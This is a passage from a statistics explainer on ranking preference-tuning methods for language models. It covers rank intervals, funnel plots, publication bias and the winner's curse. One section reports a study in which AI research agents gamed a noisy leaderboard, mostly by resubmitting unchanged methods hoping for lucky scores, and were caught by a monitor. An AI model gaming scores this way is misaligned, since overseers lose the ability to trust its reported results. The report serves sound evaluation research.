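| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | 1–17 | 1–19 |
| CalDPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | 1–17 | 1–19 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| GPO | 50.98 | 2.41 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| RobustDPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
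| CDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | 1–18 | 1–20 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | 3–19 | 1–20 |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | 3–19 | 1–20 |
| RDPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | 3–19 | 1–20 |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | 6–19 | 1–20 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | 15–20 | 1–20 |
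| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | 19–20 | 6–20 |

Plain DPO's observed rank is 12, but its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 18. Fourteen of the 20 methods could be the best. ORPO, which combines the preference step with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, has the highest average, but its interval still extends to rank 14. The ranking is much clearer at the bottom, where SimPO's interval includes only ranks 19 and 20.

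The calculation separates 43 of the 190 pairs, or 23%. Al Mohamad and colleagues call this share the estimated rankability of a table. With 95% confidence, at least that share of the pairs truly differ. For the single-seed column, the calculation separates 5 pairs, or 3%, all involving SimPO.

The results don't establish Li's conclusion that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that developers can safely use plain DPO. The simultaneous interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from −1.9 to 10.1 points, so ORPO could be slightly worse or much better. Li also states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but the typical standard error of a difference between two methods is 1.6 points, so the experiment would usually miss a 1-point difference. Wide rank intervals mean that the order of the methods is unknown, and they are not evidence that the methods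 are equally good.

The example has several defects. First, Tukey's calculation assumes equal variances, but the standard deviations range from 0.60 for ORPO to 5.13 for AlphaPO. Standard deviations estimated from five runs would differ a good deal by chance even if the true variances were equal, and Bartlett's test, a standard check for unequal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.06. But the methods with low averages also tend to have large standard deviations, which suggests that some of the difference is real.

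If so, the pooled figure overstates the uncertainty for ORPO and understates it for AlphaPO. The Games–Howell test, a version of Tukey's that uses only the two methods' variances for each pair, couldn't separate ORPO even from AlphaPO, which scored 12 points lower, because AlphaPO's five runs varied too much and were too few to measure such a large variance well. Li's tests also use separate variances. When converted into a marginal interval for plain DPO, they give 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 18.

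A more serious problem is that 12 of the methods had identical training losses under all five seeds, apparently because of the sampler fault described earlier, so 2.58 points may not be a true seed standard deviation. As a rough check, the five methods that Li retrained with working seeds, four of which are in this table, have a pooled standard deviation of 1.46 points, with only 10 degrees of freedom. Using this value for the 20 methods would lower the threshold to 4.2 points and narrow ORPO's interval to 1–12, but DPO's would still be 1–18.

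The intervals also treat each method's settings as fixed. Li used published default settings for every variant without tuning, and three variants trained abnormally. One of them, SPPO, ended with an extremely high loss but still came third. Better settings might change the true order, and running more seeds with the same settings couldn't show whether they would.

### One run per method

One run per method can't provide a seed standard deviation, so the one used for the single-seed column had to come from another source. The spread between methods can't substitute for it. If 20 single scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the methods could be identical with a seed standard deviation of 4 points, or they could all differ with no seed variation.

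Any rank interval for single runs therefore depends on an assumption about how much repeated runs would have varied. A researcher can take a standard deviation from earlier experiments, or estimate one by repeating a few of the methods and apply it to the rest. This is reasonable if the repeated runs used a similar base model, training set and test, and if each method's scores vary by a similar amount between runs. The single runs can't confirm either condition.

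Changing only the assumption about the variance has a large effect on the threshold. For 20 single runs, treating ORPO's standard deviation of 0.60 as the known value for every method would give a threshold of 3 points. Using AlphaPO's 5.13 would give 26 points, more than the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The standard deviation of 1.46 from Li's corrected runs would give a threshold of 9.4 points, with rank intervals of 1–18 for ORPO and 1–19 for plain DPO.

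A reader who has no suitable standard deviation can calculate how small it would have to be for a gap to be significant. In a table of 20 single runs, the seed standard deviation must be less than the gap divided by 5.01. For a lead of 4.1 points, like ORPO's over DPO, this limit is about 0.8 points. Most methods in Li's table varied by more than twice that, so a 4.1-point lead from single runs would be weak evidence.

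### Are the intervals too cautious?

These intervals are wide partly because the method is conservative, so they overstate the true uncertainty to some extent. When the true scores differ, Tukey's 95% rank intervals are all correct at once more than 95% of the time. Al Mohamad and colleagues simulated ten institutions whose true scores varied about as much as their standard errors. They aimed for all the intervals to be correct 90% of the time and got 99.6%.

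They also show that a researcher who assumes no two methods are exactly tied can recover some of this excess by lowering Tukey's threshold, without coverage falling below its target. For ten methods, intervals with nominal joint coverage of only 84% then reach 95%. In the simulations, the adjustment reduced the average width of a rank interval from 96% of the maximum to 92%, and from 81% to 73% when the true scores varied twice as much.

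For Li's 20 methods, interpolating between the published adjustments gives a threshold of roughly 5 points. That would shrink ORPO's interval from 1–14 to 1–12 and leave plain DPO's at 1–18. Mogstad and colleagues' staged procedure offers another improvement, probably also a small one. When Al Mohamad and colleagues applied a similar procedure to 61 hospitals, it shortened five intervals by one rank each.

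*Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) tests whole groups of entries together, so that several small differences can add up to a clear result. This method did better than Tukey's when the true scores were close or the data were noisy, but neither was always better.

Any such improvement is limited because, when all the methods are tied, Tukey's intervals are all correct together exactly 95% of the time, and a lower threshold would reduce that below 95%. A researcher who wants shorter intervals has to rule out ties, accept less confidence, ask about fewer methods or collect more data.

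The hospital data show that the procedure can find differences when they are large enough. Al Mohamad and colleagues first ranked the 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of abdominal aneurysm surgery, and nearly every interval ran from 1 to 61. A separate test found no sign that death rates differed between hospitals (*p* = 0.95). They then ranked the same hospitals by the type of surgery used, which does vary between hospitals. With the adjusted threshold and 90% confidence, only seven hospitals could be first.

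## Funnel plots

Rank intervals come from comparing every method with every other, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 methods. A funnel plot needs only 20, because it compares each method with one common target. It marks the methods that differ from the target by more than chance can easily explain. Hospital regulators use funnel plots to find institutions that deserve a closer look. David Spiegelhalter, one of the statisticians who ranked the fertility clinics, described this use in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2005). Researchers who combine many studies use a similar-looking chart with the same name to look for signs that some results went unpublished.

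### Target, precision and limits

Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, build the plot from four parts:

- The indicator is the score, plotted on the vertical axis with one point per institution.
- The target is a horizontal line, either an external standard or the average of all the institutions.
- The precision of each score runs along the horizontal axis, often as the number of patients.
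- The limits are curves above and below the target that show how far chance alone could easily move a score.

For an average of *n* observations with standard deviation σ,

limits = target ± *z* × σ/√*n*

with *z* = 1.96 for the 95% limits and 3.09 for the 99.8% limits. An institution that is exactly on target has a 5% chance of falling outside the inner pair and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the outer pair. The curves are far apart on the left, where *n* is small, and close in towards the right, like a funnel lying on its side. An analyst who knows σ and has an external target can draw them before seeing any results.

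England's hospital mortality indicator, the SHMI, is the number of deaths at a trust divided by the number expected given its patients. For a trust on target (a ratio of 1), the standard error is about 1/√(expected deaths). A small trust with 400 expected deaths has a standard error of 0.05 and 95% limits of 0.90 and 1.10. A large trust with 2,500 has a standard error of 0.02 and limits of 0.96 and 1.04. If the small trust's ratio were 1.09 and the large trust's 1.08, a league table would rank the small trust as worse. On a funnel plot, the small trust would be inside its 95% limits, but the large trust would be outside even its 99.8% limits.

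Adab, Rouse and colleagues (2002), in *Performance league tables*, found the same reversal with a close relative of the funnel plot, the control chart that engineers use to monitor factories. Of 37 NHS hospitals, hospital 24 had the highest death rate and so came last in the league table, but it lay inside the chart's limits. Hospital 19 had a lower rate but lay outside them. Adab and colleagues report, from experience and not an experiment, that the students, doctors and managers they showed the data to always noticed hospital 19 on the chart and never in the table. Part of the difference comes from the chart's stricter limits, which were equivalent to 99.8%. Hospital 24 would have counted as an outlier at 95%.

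A funnel plot doesn't rank entries, because an entry's horizontal position depends on its precision, not its rank. A reader can still see which point is highest, but the plot doesn't support ordering the points inside the limits. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* calls it inappropriate to rank trusts by the indicator at all.

The limits do not account for the number of entries. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted changes in MRSA infection rates at 168 trusts, 16 trusts lay outside the 95% limits, but chance alone would put about eight there. They make a similar point about HealthGrades, an American rating system that uses 90% limits and labels 10% to 15% of hospitals significantly bad and another 10% to 15% significantly good. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each group, so between a third and a half of the labels are probably false.

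### When too many entries fall outside

Sometimes far more entries lie outside the limits than chance and a few unusual institutions could explain, which statisticians call overdispersion. Hospital trusts may treat patients who differ in ways that the adjustment misses, or their quality of care may differ. Large numbers of deaths also make small differences statistically significant. According to NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), 118 trusts recorded about 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026, an average of roughly 2,400 each. At that size, the simple 95% limits are only about 4% from the target.

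The first correction multiplies the width of the limits by a factor estimated from the data. For each entry *i*, let *z*ᵢ be its distance from the target divided by its standard error. The overdispersion factor φ is the average of the squared values *z*ᵢ². It is close to 1 if only chance is at work, and the corrected limits are

target ± *z* × SE × √φ

This amounts to assuming that the standard errors are all too small by the same ratio.

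The second correction assumes that the standard errors are right but that the institutions' true values differ, with a variance of τ². The limits become

target ± *z* × √(SE² + τ²)

If all *K* entries have the same standard error, the estimate is τ² = SE² × (*K*φ/(*K* − 1) − 1), or zero if that is negative. For hospitals, more patients reduce SE but not τ, so the limits become almost parallel on the right of the plot. *Stafford Hospital*, a *Significance* magazine article about monitoring hospital deaths, describes the result as "more like a fallen oak than a funnel". In the SHMI data it discusses, 34 trusts lay above the simple limits but only 10 above the corrected ones.

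The choice of correction can determine whether a regulator notices a hospital. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after emergency admission at 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire, later the subject of a public inquiry, lay outside the 99.8% limits with the additive correction but inside them with the multiplicative one, which doubled the width of the funnel for every trust. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive correction because it usually fits the data better.

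Either estimate depends on the extreme entries that the plot is supposed to detect. A few extreme institutions raise φ, which widens the limits until those institutions fall inside. Analysts therefore reduce the influence of extreme values before estimating the spread. Trimming leaves out, say, the highest and lowest 10% of the *z*ᵢ values. Winsorizing keeps those entries but replaces their values with the nearest remaining ones. With both methods, these entries still appear on the plot with their real scores.

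Both procedures overcorrect when there are no real outliers. Trimming a tenth of the values from each end of a normal distribution leaves only 44% of its variance, and Winsorizing the same share leaves 68%. The Health and Social Care Information Centre's *SHMI specification* (2015) trims 10% at each end and applies no correction for the lost variance. If the trusts' ratios were normally distributed and real differences caused nearly all the spread, limits labelled 95% and calculated this way would exclude about 20% of trusts.

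In the year to March 2026, 19 of the 118 trusts (16%) lay outside the funnel plot's limits. If the method hasn't changed since 2015, that is no more than a normal distribution would produce, so it isn't evidence of a separate group of unusual trusts. But the differences do seem to last. Among the 19, seven of the eight trusts with fewer deaths than expected had also been low the year before, and five of the eleven with more had also been high. NHS England describes a high ratio of actual to expected deaths as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, not as a measure of poor care.

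### Limits for the 20 versions of DPO

For alignment methods, each point is a method's average score and the number of runs takes the place of the number of patients. The 20 DPO variants in Li's comparison have an overall average of 49.1% on GSM8K and a pooled standard deviation between runs of about 2.6 points, which gives these limits:

| Runs | Standard error | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
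| 1 | 2.6 | 44.0–54.2 | 41.1–57.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 46.2–52.0 | 44.5–53.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 46.8–51.4 | 45.5–52.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 47.5–50.7 | 46.6–51.6 |

Li ran every variant five times. The next table shows where eight of the variants fall on the funnel plot, and where they would fall if the same scores had each come from one run.

| Method | Average | Position with five runs | Position with one run |
|---|---|---|---|
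| ORPO | 53.89 | Above 99.8% limit | Inside |
| SPPO | 52.60 | Above 95% limit | Inside |
| IPO | 52.36 | Above 95% limit | Inside |
| KTO | 50.48 | Inside | Inside |
| DPO | 49.76 | Inside | Inside |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | Below 95% limit | Inside |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | Below 99.8% limit | Below 95% limit |
| SimPO | 38.23 | Below 99.8% limit | Below 99.8% limit |

With five runs, 10 of the 20 variants lie outside the 95% limits, where about one would be expected by chance. ORPO and DPOP lie above the upper 99.8% limit, and AlphaPO and SimPO lie below the lower one. If the standard deviation is right, the variants are very unlikely to be equally good.

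A variant can be above the upper limit without clearly beating plain DPO. IPO is 3.3 points above the group average, more than the 2.3 needed to fall outside the 95% limits, but it leads DPO by only 2.6 points because DPO is also above average. The funnel treats the group average as exact, whereas DPO's score comes from five runs and has its own error. The standard error of the difference between two methods is 2.6 × √(2/5), or 1.6 points, so a single comparison at the 5% level requires a lead of 3.2 points. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would be enough if someone had picked ORPO in advance. A researcher who tests all 19 variants against DPO, and divides the 5% among them, needs a lead of about 5 points. Li reached the same conclusion using a separate variance for each method, with a p-value of 0.013 for ORPO against a threshold of 0.0026.

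The group average is also a poor target here because SimPO and AlphaPO drag it down. Without those two it would be 50.1, and IPO would fall just inside the 95% limits. Whether a method is "above average" depends on which other methods the plot includes. A developer who currently uses plain DPO should put DPO's score at the centre of the plot and allow for the error in that score, with limits of ± *z* × σ × √(1/*n* + 1/5). These never get narrower than 2.3 points at the 95% level, however many runs the new method has, because DPO has only five.

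### Correcting the limits for methods

Half the entries fall outside the 95% limits, so the data are clearly overdispersed. The raw factor φ is 10.8, but most of it comes from SimPO and AlphaPO. Winsorizing the two highest and two lowest entries reduces φ to 4.5, which widens the limits by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1. The same data give an additive standard deviation τ of about 2.2 points. The table compares the resulting 95% limits.

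| Runs | No correction | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0–54.2 | 38.3–59.9 | 42.4–55.8 |
| 5 | 46.8–51.4 | 44.3–53.9 | 44.1–54.1 |
| 10 | 47.5–50.7 | 45.7–52.5 | 44.4–53.8 |
| 100 | 48.6–49.6 | 48.0–50.2 | 44.7–53.5 |

At five runs the two corrections nearly agree, and only AlphaPO and SimPO remain outside the limits. The corrections diverge at other numbers of runs, but Li's data can't show which is right because every variant has five. The additive correction makes sense if the seed standard deviation is correct and the methods differ. If the runs were not independent, the standard errors would be too small and the multiplicative correction would be more appropriate. The faulty seeds in Li's software make dependence between runs a serious possibility.

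A regulator comparing hospitals treats moderate differences as background and looks for exceptions, but a researcher ranking methods usually wants to measure moderate differences. ORPO moved back inside the funnel after the correction, which shows only that it isn't exceptional among DPO variants that differ by a few points. It could still be a better choice than most of them. The corrected plot is useful for spotting a method that has probably failed, such as SimPO in this test, or a result to check for a bug.

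### One run each

If every method has one run, the funnel shrinks to a single column of points with a mark for each limit, and the plot shows nothing that a list of scores and two cut-offs wouldn't. Li's 20 variants also form a single column, since each has five runs, but the repeated runs provide the standard deviation that sets the limits. Single runs don't provide one, and neither correction can help, because both start from a known standard error.

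As with rank intervals, the width of the limits has to come from repeated runs, in this experiment or a similar one, not from the spread of the entries. Most entries would fall inside limits based on that spread whether the methods were identical or very different. Here, the standard deviation of the 20 averages is 3.9 points, which would put the 95% limits at 41.4 and 56.8, with only SimPO outside.

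### Funnel plots of published studies

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. On its funnel plot, each point is a study and the centre line is the combined estimate. The axes are usually the other way round, with the size of the effect along the bottom and the most precise studies at the top. If there is no bias and all the studies estimate the same effect, the points form a symmetrical, upside-down funnel, with small studies scattered widely at the bottom. If small studies with weak results stay unpublished, one of the lower corners is empty.

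Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and researchers publish a comparison only when the new method wins by more than 1.96 standard errors. The published gains then average 2.34 standard errors, which is 4.7 points for papers with a standard error of 2 points but only 1.2 points for papers with a standard error of half a point. The reported gains shrink as precision grows, although the true gain is always zero.

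Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, turned this pattern into a test. They fit a straight line to the studies:

effect/SE = *a* + *b* × (1/SE)

Multiplying both sides by SE gives effect = *b* + *a* × SE. So *b* is the effect predicted for a perfectly precise study, and *a* is how much the reported effect rises per unit of standard error. If the funnel is symmetrical, *a* is near zero. In the invented example, *a* is 2.34 and *b* is zero.

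To see whether asymmetry predicts errors, Egger and colleagues compared each of eight meta-analyses with a later large trial. Four agreed with the trial, and four showed a larger benefit. The test detected asymmetry in three of the four that disagreed and in none of the others. This is encouraging, but it rests on only eight cases. They then found asymmetry in 38% of 37 meta-analyses from leading medical journals and 13% of 38 from the Cochrane database of systematic reviews.

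The 13% is hardly evidence of bias, since Egger and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1, a threshold that alone produces false alarms in 10% of unbiased meta-analyses. They also ran a weighted and an unweighted version of each test and kept the one with the more extreme *a*, which makes false alarms more common. The 38% is too high for false alarms to explain.

### Other causes of asymmetry

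Egger and colleagues listed several explanations besides unpublished studies, but many later users ignored them. *The case of the misleading funnel plot* notes that the article had more than 800 citations by December 2005 and that many readers apparently got no further than its title. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, give the main alternatives:

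- The effect may really be larger in small studies, for example because early trials choose patients at high risk, who benefit most.
- Small studies may be less rigorous, which tends to exaggerate effects.
- The measure of effect may be mathematically linked to its standard error.
- The pattern may be due to chance.

Sterne and colleagues give the example of magnesium after a heart attack. Small trials suggested that it saved lives, but a very large one, ISIS-4, found no benefit. The funnel plot is clearly asymmetric, yet many of the favourable small trials weren't statistically significant. If journals had rejected trials for lack of significance, these trials should have been missing from the plot. They think that flaws in the small trials, or improvements in other treatments, are plausible explanations for the asymmetry.

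Each alternative has a counterpart in safety research. Papers with many seeds may use smaller base models because these take less compute to train, and a method may work better or worse on small models. Papers with one seed may also use less carefully tuned baselines. With percentages, the measure is linked to its error. A model that already gives safe answers 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, and its score has a smaller sampling error than a score near 50%. A plot of gains from different starting points would therefore show larger gains where the standard error is larger, even if every experiment had been published.

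Asymmetry tests also often miss bias. Sterne and colleagues advise against using one with fewer than ten studies, or when all the studies have similar standard errors. Suppose that a third of papers use one seed per method, a third use three and a third use five, with a seed standard deviation of 2.6 points. Suppose also that bias inflates each reported gain by one standard error (*a* = 1), so that papers with one seed report gains about 2 points larger than papers with five. With ten papers, Egger's test at the 10% level would detect this bias only about 20% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 70 papers.

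### Reported gains in machine learning

There seems to be no published funnel plot of the gains reported for alignment methods, but there is good reason to suspect that one would be lopsided. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that experiments too small to detect plausible improvements were widespread in natural language processing. It warned that statistically significant gains in such experiments probably exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong.

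The closest evidence comes from medical machine learning. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) examined published models that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Reported accuracy fell as the sample grew, although more data should make a model at least as accurate. Saidi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting (tuning a model until it fits the peculiarities of its test data) and to publication bias, both of which distort results most in small samples. They modeled the two biases to estimate how accurate diagnosis from scans would be with unlimited data.

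| Disorder | Corrected estimate | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

The results of the later studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fall within the 95% intervals. If the later autism study is right, the corrected estimate for autism is still 12 points too high. The correction evidently can't replace a large study.

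Some researchers have drawn funnel plots for experiments on how people use AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of collaboration between people and AI that is updated automatically as new papers appear, applied Egger's test to two outcomes. For the first, whether people with AI outperform people alone, smaller experiments reported larger effects (*p* < 0.001). For the second, whether the combination outperforms both the person and the AI, *AutoAnalysis* found no significant asymmetry (*p* = 0.098), although the result would have been significant at Egger and colleagues' original threshold of 0.1. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the thinner side of the plot, added none for either outcome.

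*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had the same conflict between tests. With 12 studies, Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.018, but trim-and-fill added no studies. The paper attributes the asymmetry to the small number of studies and the large differences between them, and concludes that the risk of publication bias is low. Twelve studies are too few to tell whether publication bias is present.

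A plot of safety papers could show each paper's reported gain over the standard method against its number of seeds. If the gains shrank steadily as the number of seeds rose, even among papers with similar base models and tests, readers would have a reason to discount gains from single runs. The main obstacle is that few papers repeat their training, so most of the points would fall at one seed.

The size of the test is easier to find in a paper, but it is a weak substitute because a longer test does not reduce the variation between runs. A funnel plotted against test size would barely narrow, and an asymmetry test would have little power.

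Many papers also don't report enough to calculate a gain and its error. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of more than 2,000 machine-learning reports, recorded only whether each result was an improvement, which rules out a funnel plot. It looked for publication bias by comparing how often preprints and papers with a named journal or conference reported improvements. A similar comparison is possible for alignment methods, but a higher rate among published papers could also mean that reviewers picked the better methods.

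Rerunning the methods is a more direct check. Li points out that the papers introducing DPO's variants each claimed an improvement, which the controlled comparison couldn't confirm. Li compares this with a 2018 study by Lucic and others, in which most variants of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, failed to outperform the original under equal conditions. Such a study serves the same purpose as the large trial in each of Egger and colleagues' pairs, and Li's table includes all 20 results, whether favourable or not. But a gain that doesn't reappear may have causes other than selective publication. The original papers used other base models and tests, and Li's five runs could have been too few to detect a small gain.

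## Why the top entry is overestimated and how to correct it

Even without selective publication, ORPO's top score in Li's table of DPO variants is probably too high. A method can come first because it is good, because it was lucky, or both, so the top score tends to contain more good luck than the others. This selection bias, which economists call the winner's curse, grows with the number of methods tried.

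### How large the bias is

Suppose several methods are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The best score then exceeds the true score by an average of 1.2 standard errors with 5 methods, 1.9 with 20 and 2.6 with 150.

Real differences between methods reduce the bias, because a method that is truly better needs less luck to come first. If the true scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of τ, then

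expected excess of the top score = *c* × SE²/√(SE² + τ²)

where *c* is the multiplier for equal methods and SE is the standard error of each score. The table gives the excess in standard errors.

| Methods | All equally good | τ = 1 standard error | τ = 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The invented methods A to E, whose true scores range from 68 to 74, show the same effect. With one run each and a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the top observed score averages 75.0, but the true score of the method that earned it averages 73.2. With four runs each, these averages are 74.2 and 73.6, so the overestimate falls from 1.8 points to 0.6.

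More runs don't always solve the problem. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) point out in *Inference on Winners* that the bias depends on how close the best options are relative to the noise. Two methods that differ by a tenth of a point are practically tied even after 16 runs each, and the one ranked first will usually have been luckier.

The same process tends to make scores at the bottom of a table too low, as *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) notes. The table therefore exaggerates the gap between the best and worst entries at both ends.

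### The best of 150 methods

This bias matters more now that AI agents can try far more methods than a human team could. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks.

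For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The results went onto a shared leaderboard, and the agents could read and extend each other's code. Across all runs, they proposed 1,601 methods.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. On each benchmark,

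share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

with scores between 0 and 1. The leaderboard used the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also had to pass checks on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

The agents' best method beat the best idea from human researchers on all seven failures for which they had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues state that the agents' figure is the best score among roughly 150 methods, so it is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

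They don't estimate the size of this bias, but the benchmarks average around 200 questions, which allows a rough calculation. Suppose a method raises the score on each of four benchmarks from 50% to 75%, closing half the gap. Each new score has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, or 6.1% of the gap, and averaging the four benchmarks halves this to about 3%. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors of this size, the best would appear to close about 8% more of the gap than it did.

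The true bias could be smaller than calculated. The agents' methods improved during the search, so many early ones had no realistic chance of winning. All the methods were also tested on the same questions, so they share part of their error. The bias could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out random variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues ran each human idea with three seeds but report no repeated seeds for the agents' methods, and the winning method for deception had its seed fixed at 42.

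The comparison with humans was uneven for the same reason. There were 30 human ideas, or about four per failure. If every method were equally good, the best of 150 single runs would beat the best of four three-run averages by about two standard errors, or 6% of the gap in this example. That is far too little to explain the result for deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

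### Reruns that hope for luck

A noisy leaderboard rewards repeated attempts, and some agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to read every agent's work, including its reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard, but no flagged attempt became the method that the paper reports.

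Removing these attempts doesn't remove the selection bias. An agent that makes ten harmless changes to the leading method gets ten chances at a lucky score. If the changes have no real effect, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high, just as if the agent had run the same method ten times. Human researchers who keep adjusting a method until its score improves create the same bias without breaking any rule.

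### Testing the winner on something new

Chen and colleagues checked the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw, with an audit tool called Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

On the held-out benchmark, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The leaderboard ranking didn't use the held-out scores, so selection can't have inflated them. But for the other two checks, Chen and colleagues chose the leading method with the highest held-out score, so that score is slightly inflated, by up to 0.85 standard errors if the method is the best of three. They therefore treat the held-out benchmark as a validation set and Petri, which played no part in the choice,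 as the real test.

These checks correct different errors:

| Check | Luck in the original test | Luck in training | Tuning to particular benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test of the same trained model | Corrected | Not corrected | Corrected |
| New training run, original test | Partly corrected | Corrected | Not corrected |
| New training run on a larger model, new test | Corrected | Corrected | Corrected |

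The option in the last row looks best, but a lower score there could mean either that the original result was lucky or that the method works less well on the larger model.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why retraining alone isn't enough. A team of agents optimized for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. When Chen and colleagues retrained the winning method, it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. The high score was reproducible, but the improvement was specific to the benchmark the agents had optimized for.

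They also audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the failures, with 100 audits per method. Lower ratings are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard clearly separated bad methods from decent ones, but the winner was hardly safer than a method from the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may provide no further information, that small models may have reached their limit, or that further gains may be too slow to detect with four methods. Selection bias could also contribute, because methods near the top lead partly by luck, which an audit doesn't reproduce. There are too few data to distinguish between these explanations.

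Selection can also make a method look harmless when it isn't. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, but each fall was within its margin of error, so every method passed the check. If the methods had no real effect on this skill, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. In a separate search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed a check on excessive refusals by 0.001 on a 10-point scale. A search for the highest score among methods that pass a noisy check tends to find some that passed by luck.

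### Fresh runs for the finalists

The simplest correction is to rerun the best few methods with new seeds and report only the new results. Suppose a researcher tries 20 methods once each, then runs the top four another five times. This takes 40 runs instead of the 100 needed to run all 20 methods five times.

The first run of each finalist shouldn't count towards its reported score. If the 20 methods are equally good, the winner's first run is 1.9 seed standard deviations too high on average. Including it in an average of six runs would leave a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. The original runs can still help decide which finalist is best, because that decision benefits from all the available data.

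Choosing the best of the four new averages introduces another, smaller bias. If the methods were equally good, this bias would be about 0.46 seed standard deviations, a quarter of the original. A researcher who needs an unbiased score can choose the winner first and then score it on a few additional runs.

Retesting takes little compute compared with a large search. Running three finalists five more times for each of the ten failures would have added 150 training runs to Chen and colleagues' study, less than a tenth of the number of methods their agents proposed.

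A researcher who already has several runs of every method and can't run more can choose the winner with half the runs and estimate its score from the other half. Cross-fitting, a variant of this, also swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In the invented example, B wins in the first set of runs and scores 70.9 in the second. C wins in the second set and scores 71.7 in the first. The cross-fitted estimate is 71.3, well below the winning scores of 75.3 and 75.1.

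This example also shows a weakness of cross-fitting. The estimate combines the scores of two different methods, neither of which is A, the method that has the highest average over both sets and is truly the best. Splitting the data removes the bias from the estimate but makes the choice worse. In simulations by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey based on a job-training trial, using only half the data to choose a site reduced the chosen site's true benefit by about a quarter.

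### Correcting for having won

A statistical correction can use all the data for both purposes. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey start from the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. In the first set of invented runs, B won with 75.3 and D came second with 74.1. If B had scored below 74.1, the researcher would have been asking about D instead. B's score therefore comes from the part of its bell curve above 74.1.

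The corrected estimate is the true score for which 75.3 would be the median of that part of the curve:

P(score > 75.3, given that score > 74.1) = ½

With a standard error of 2 points, the corrected estimate of B's score is 73.7, 1.6 points below its observed score and much closer to its true score of 73.0. If the runner-up had scored 68, the estimate would have stayed at 75.3, because B would have won even without much luck.

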